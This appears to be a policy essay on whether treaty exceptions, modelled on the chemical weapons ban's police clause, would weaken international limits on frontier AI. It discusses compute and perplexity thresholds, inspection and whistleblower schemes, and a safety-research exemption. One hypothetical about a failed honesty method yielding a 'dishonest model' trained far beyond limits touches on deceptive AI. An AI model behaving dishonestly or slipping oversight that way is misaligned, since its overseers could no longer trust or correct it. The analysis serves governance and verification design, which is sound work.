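Suppose a company approves 5,000 people to use its least restricted model and misjudges one in every thousand, so that five dangerous people get access. In cybersecurity, those five join a large number of criminals who already have other tools, and defenders can repair the flaws they exploit. In biology, one such person might be enough to start an epidemic, and nobody can immunize the world's population overnight. The exception for biologists should therefore be much narrower than the one for cyber defenders.

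A ban can be too strict if it stops defenders while attackers carry on. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped developing AI on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A limit that bound only the more careful companies would gain a similar delay at best. Defenders could use those months to repair software, but only if they had access to the strongest models. That is the best argument for trusted access, and it depends on people making the repairs. If reports of flaws arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them, paying maintainers to make repairs would probably do more good than approving another thousand users to find more flaws.

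The argument for giving trusted groups access is weaker for superintelligence. Giving a trusted group early access to a hacking tool can help everyone else prepare, but a system that nobody knows how to control is dangerous even in trusted hands, and vetting the users would not help with that. An exception for safety research would still be necessary, but each project should need approval from outsiders before training starts, and armies should have to meet the same conditions as everyone else.

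## Does the chemical case carry over to AI? The argument premise by premise

Someone who wants limits on AI to have no exceptions could argue from the chemical weapons ban as follows:

1. The law-enforcement exception made the ban ambiguous, and states exploited the ambiguity.
2. This weakened the ban more than open violations did.
3. The exceptions that people propose for AI have the features that caused the trouble.
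4. No safeguard makes up for those features.
5. Exceptions would therefore weaken limits on AI in the same way.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and the claims about open violations and safeguards are too strong as they stand.

### Did states exploit the ambiguity?

The exception left the Convention ambiguous. States disagreed for years about whether police could spray an anaesthetic into a building, and they can still disagree about whether police may deliver one by dart.

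The word "exploited" is more doubtful. Koremenos (2012), a political scientist who studies treaty design, argues that negotiators sometimes leave out important provisions on purpose. For example, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no provisions on punishment, while the International Coffee Agreements specify punishments in great detail. Perhaps the chemical negotiators left "law enforcement" undefined because some governments would have rejected a narrower meaning. If so, those governments later used a freedom they had bargained for.

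That would fit Meselson and Perry Robinson's account of the 1992 talks. But other governments, such as Germany's, thought they had agreed to something narrower, and the ambiguity did damage whether or not anyone acted in bad faith. Russia used a gas on hostages, and four governments later cited the exception to defend their choice of police methods. States did use the ambiguity to keep an option open. The evidence that they used it to arm is much weaker, and nobody has shown that a state built an arsenal for war under cover of police work.

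### Ambiguity compared with open violation

Open violations have done more harm than the exception for police use, because Syria's attacks and the tear-gas attacks in Ukraine had little or nothing to do with disagreement about what police may do. The exception did more than the violations to make the rule unclear. A majority could eventually clarify the rule by vote, but voting can't make a determined violator stop.

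Narrow exceptions are worth drafting even if defiance of the bans has done more damage than broad exceptions, because drafters can choose an exception's wording but can't control how a hostile government behaves.

### Exceptions as the price of agreement

Some political scientists would object to the whole argument, because they think flexible terms help states to cooperate. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos explains vague wording and reservations as rational choices by states that want an agreement. (A reservation is a statement by which a state exempts itself from part of a treaty when it joins.)

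Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, use game theory to study escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend its obligations without breaking an agreement. In their model, two governments bargain over the penalty for using the clause, then repeatedly set trade barriers without knowing how hard their own industries will press for protection in future. Without an escape clause, a government under severe pressure breaks the agreement, and cooperation may collapse. With one, the government raises its barriers for a while, accepts the penalty and then resumes its obligations.

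The penalty for using an escape clause has to be moderate. If it is too high, governments abandon the agreement in a crisis, and if it is too low, they use the clause so often that the agreement achieves little. Rosendorff and Milner conclude that, with the right penalty, escape clauses make agreements easier to reach and more durable.

By this standard the law-enforcement exception was badly designed, because it places no burden on governments that use it. Russia faced no penalty under the Convention for the Moscow gas and never disclosed the formula. A better clause might have required any government that used such a chemical to report within days what it had used and how many people had died, and to compensate the victims.

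But the comparison with trade is imperfect, because a government can raise a tariff overnight, while a police force needs the chemical, the equipment and the training before a siege begins. An escape clause in a weapons ban would therefore have to allow stocks even in years when they aren't needed. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, had no escape clause, and this may be one reason why.

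The Chemical Weapons Convention would probably not exist in anything like its present form if it had banned police tear gas. About 130 member states later declared riot control agents, and many would have been reluctant to give them up. The Convention also forbids reservations to its articles, so a government that wanted more freedom could not exempt only itself and had to get the wording loosened for everyone.

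Vague wording may therefore have been one of the concessions needed to reach agreement in 1992. The gap in the reporting rules may have resulted more from haste. In *Making and bending international rules*, Pelc raises the problem of how treaties in general can allow the flexibility that governments need while preventing its abuse. Limits on AI face the same practical problem.

### Do exceptions for AI have the same faults?

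The chemical exception caused trouble because nobody had defined its purpose, states did not have to report most of what they held, and each government judged its own case. AI exceptions vary too much to be judged together. The European Union's exception for live face recognition avoids all three faults, but the EU's exclusion for national security has much the same ones.

AI also differs from chemicals in ways that better wording can't remove.

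#### Copying

A limit on quantity means little for software, since one copy can become thousands. Research is also hard to limit. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight high-end AI chips to work out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

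Training the largest models, unlike copying them, takes thousands of chips, which need buildings and power. Copying is therefore a serious problem for a clause that lets armies keep forbidden software, but a smaller one for a limit on training.

#### General use

Many chemicals have both peaceful and hostile uses, and the general purpose criterion deals with that fairly well. An army that wants to use a sedative on the enemy needs munitions, which inspectors can find. But a person can turn an AI model from defending a network to attacking one by typing a different instruction.

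Governments also want AI much more than they want poison gas. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions. By its assessment, chemical weapons are unreliable and armies have conventional substitutes for most purposes, which made restraint easier. Military and economic competition both drive AI development, so it would continue even if only companies or only armies agreed to slow down. The ratings are one author's judgement, but the point about demand is convincing. It suggests that governments and companies would try harder to exploit a loose AI exception than they have the chemical one.

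#### Measurement

AI has no unit of danger comparable to a tonne of nerve agent, which is the same in every country. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four set a limit on computing power, and their upper limits on training range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls limits on large training runs "an imprecise approach". Some large runs may be safe, and much of the danger may come from what developers do with a model after its initial training.

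Measuring the finished model is no easier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, the text-prediction score. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece. Comparing the scores directly would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

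Companies could fix that problem by measuring perplexity per word or per character. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) raises a more serious objection. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A limit based on perplexity would push companies to do more of their work at that stage.

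No one can tell how far an exception goes beyond a limit without being able to measure what the limit restricts. For example, a laboratory allowed to exceed a perplexity limit slightly for research might end up with a far more capable model.

#### Law and procedure

Most limits on AI are still proposals, so exceptions have had little chance to weaken them. Drafters can still avoid the mistakes made in the 1992 text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but governments can also demand exceptions before agreeing to a rule, or reject it altogether.

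The CCW talks on autonomous weapons show how far that can go. According to Løvold, a clear majority at the November 2026 conference supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been deleted.

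The same procedure would make a bad exception hard to repair. OPCW members could eventually outvote the governments that wanted to keep the police option, but at the CCW, a government that benefited from a vague exception could block attempts to clarify it. A new protocol could reduce this problem by letting its members settle questions of meaning with a two-thirds vote, but including that rule would first require consensus.

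### Can safeguards make up for the faults?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a counterexample to the claim that no safeguard can keep an exception for permitted uses from weakening a ban. It sets limits on nerve-agent research and requires inspections, and as far as anyone knows, these safeguards have worked.

AI would need different safeguards, and some could be better than those for chemicals. Inspectors who find a drum of sedative learn little about what its owner intends, but software development usually leaves code and records of experiments. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research. Laboratories could register sensitive projects in advance. To protect commercial secrets, an AI system could review their code and report only possible violations. Inspectors could work full-time inside laboratories, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since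 1978.

Scher also suggests paying whistleblowers. The American financial regulator gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Employees often know what a project is really for, so paying them to report violations could help with the problem that chemical inspectors couldn't solve.

Scher admits that some of his methods are not ready to use and that others may prove undesirable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want AI companies to log all their computing work and disclose the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They also see limits in their basic method, which they think would not withstand the pressure to cheat during a real slowdown, but they think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company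 held to 20% could be using 26%, nearly a third more than its limit.

A harder objection is that governments might refuse strong safeguards for a technology they want so much. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, as a warning about agreements that nobody can verify. Finke (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that states accepted international nuclear inspections, despite losing some sovereignty, because they strongly believed the risk of nuclear war was unacceptable. Governments that feared AI as much might do the same.

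The nuclear precedent only partly supports Finke, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes inspections compulsory for members without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear-armed members open civilian sites voluntarily. In AI, the United States and China, which have the most to hide, would have to accept the strictest inspections.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that researchers suggest norms, voluntary transparency and networks of experts where formal verification is too difficult. Those would help honest governments reassure one another, but the biological weapons ban had similar measures from 1987, and the Soviet programme continued while they were in place.

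Safeguards can therefore make an exception tolerable, but governments' willingness to accept them varies from one limit to another. The chemical case still supports a narrower but useful conclusion, that an exception is likely to weaken a limit on AI if its purpose is vague, using it carries no burden, and nobody outside can check it.

### Three clauses compared

The table applies the five questions to three AI exceptions: the clause on retained autonomous weapons in the December 2025 CCW draft, the EU's exception for live face recognition by police, and the exception for safety evaluations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

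| Question | Retained autonomous weapons | Live face recognition | Safety research above the training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose defined? | Partly; "training" is loose | Yes | No |
| Quantity capped? | No figure | By time, place and people sought | No upper limit |
| Declared? | No | Yes, to national regulators | Yes, before training starts |
| Open to inspection? | No | Yes, by national regulators | Yes, by international staff |
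| Who decides disputes? | Nobody named | Courts | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |

#### Retained autonomous weapons

The answers for this clause are the worst, but drafters could easily improve two of them by copying the cluster munitions treaty's narrower definition of training and its duty to report.

Quantity is harder to limit. A treaty could cap the number of machines and require armies to keep the software at one declared site, on computers with no outside connection. Inspectors could count the machines but could not rule out hidden copies of the software.

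The most useful change would be to the ban itself, because a government could escape it by claiming that its weapon had lawful uses. If the treaty instead banned any weapon able to select and attack people without a human decision, a laboratory with a prototype would have to rely on the exception and meet its conditions. The clause dropped out of the talks in 2026, but governments could revive it in the instrument they are to draft by 2028.

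#### Police face recognition

The EU's exception does well on all five questions, and the main disputes have been about searches that may fall outside it. The most helpful change would be to apply the Act's list of serious crimes to any search of footage from a demonstration, however much later police run it. Hungarian police could not then identify marchers a week later for a petty offence. Police also could not use the technology to find a pickpocket in the same crowd, unless the theft was on the list, but that seems acceptable if it lets people protest without being identified.

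Closing the gap for national security would be up to national parliaments. They could require a security service to get a judge's permission before it searched for faces on police cameras. Without such a law, police could still ask the security service to run a search that a judge had refused them.

#### Safety research above a training limit

Under the draft treaty, a developer planning a training run of more than 10²² operations must first give officials access to all its code and data. Officials may ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The exception for safety evaluations allows runs above the 10²⁴ limit under the technical body's oversight.

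These are strong checks, but the draft doesn't define a safety evaluation or limit the size of an exempt run. Suppose a laboratory asks to train a model with 10²⁶ operations to test whether a new method keeps very capable models honest. The purpose is genuine, but if the method fails, the laboratory will have a dishonest model trained with a hundred times the permitted computing power.

A better definition of safety research would help only a little, because the same work can improve both safety and capability. Finke warns that companies would work hard to satisfy any condition for loosening a limit, whatever the condition was meant to achieve. They would have the same reason to describe their most ambitious projects as safety research.

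A cap would do more. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues assume, researchers could use a run ten times over the limit to see roughly what a run at the limit could produce two years later, which would give them time to prepare. The cap would also bound the danger if officials approved the wrong project.

Two further conditions would make the exception much safer. The laboratory should have to show that no existing model would suit its study, much as the judges in the whaling case expected Japan to consider methods that did not kill whales. Between 50 and 100 models exceeded 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, so many studies would need no exemption. The laboratory should also have to keep the new model at the monitored site, never sell access to it, and destroy it when the study ends.

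The draft may be too strict about new safety methods. Training runs above 10²² operations can use only methods on an approved list, and a new method would not be on it. The technical body could approve such a method for a single experiment without allowing other developers to use it.

The same exception would be much weaker in a voluntary agreement between AI companies if each company decided which of its own projects counted as safety research, because a company could get around its limit by calling a project safety research. Outside auditors with access to the companies' computing records would have to make that decision instead.
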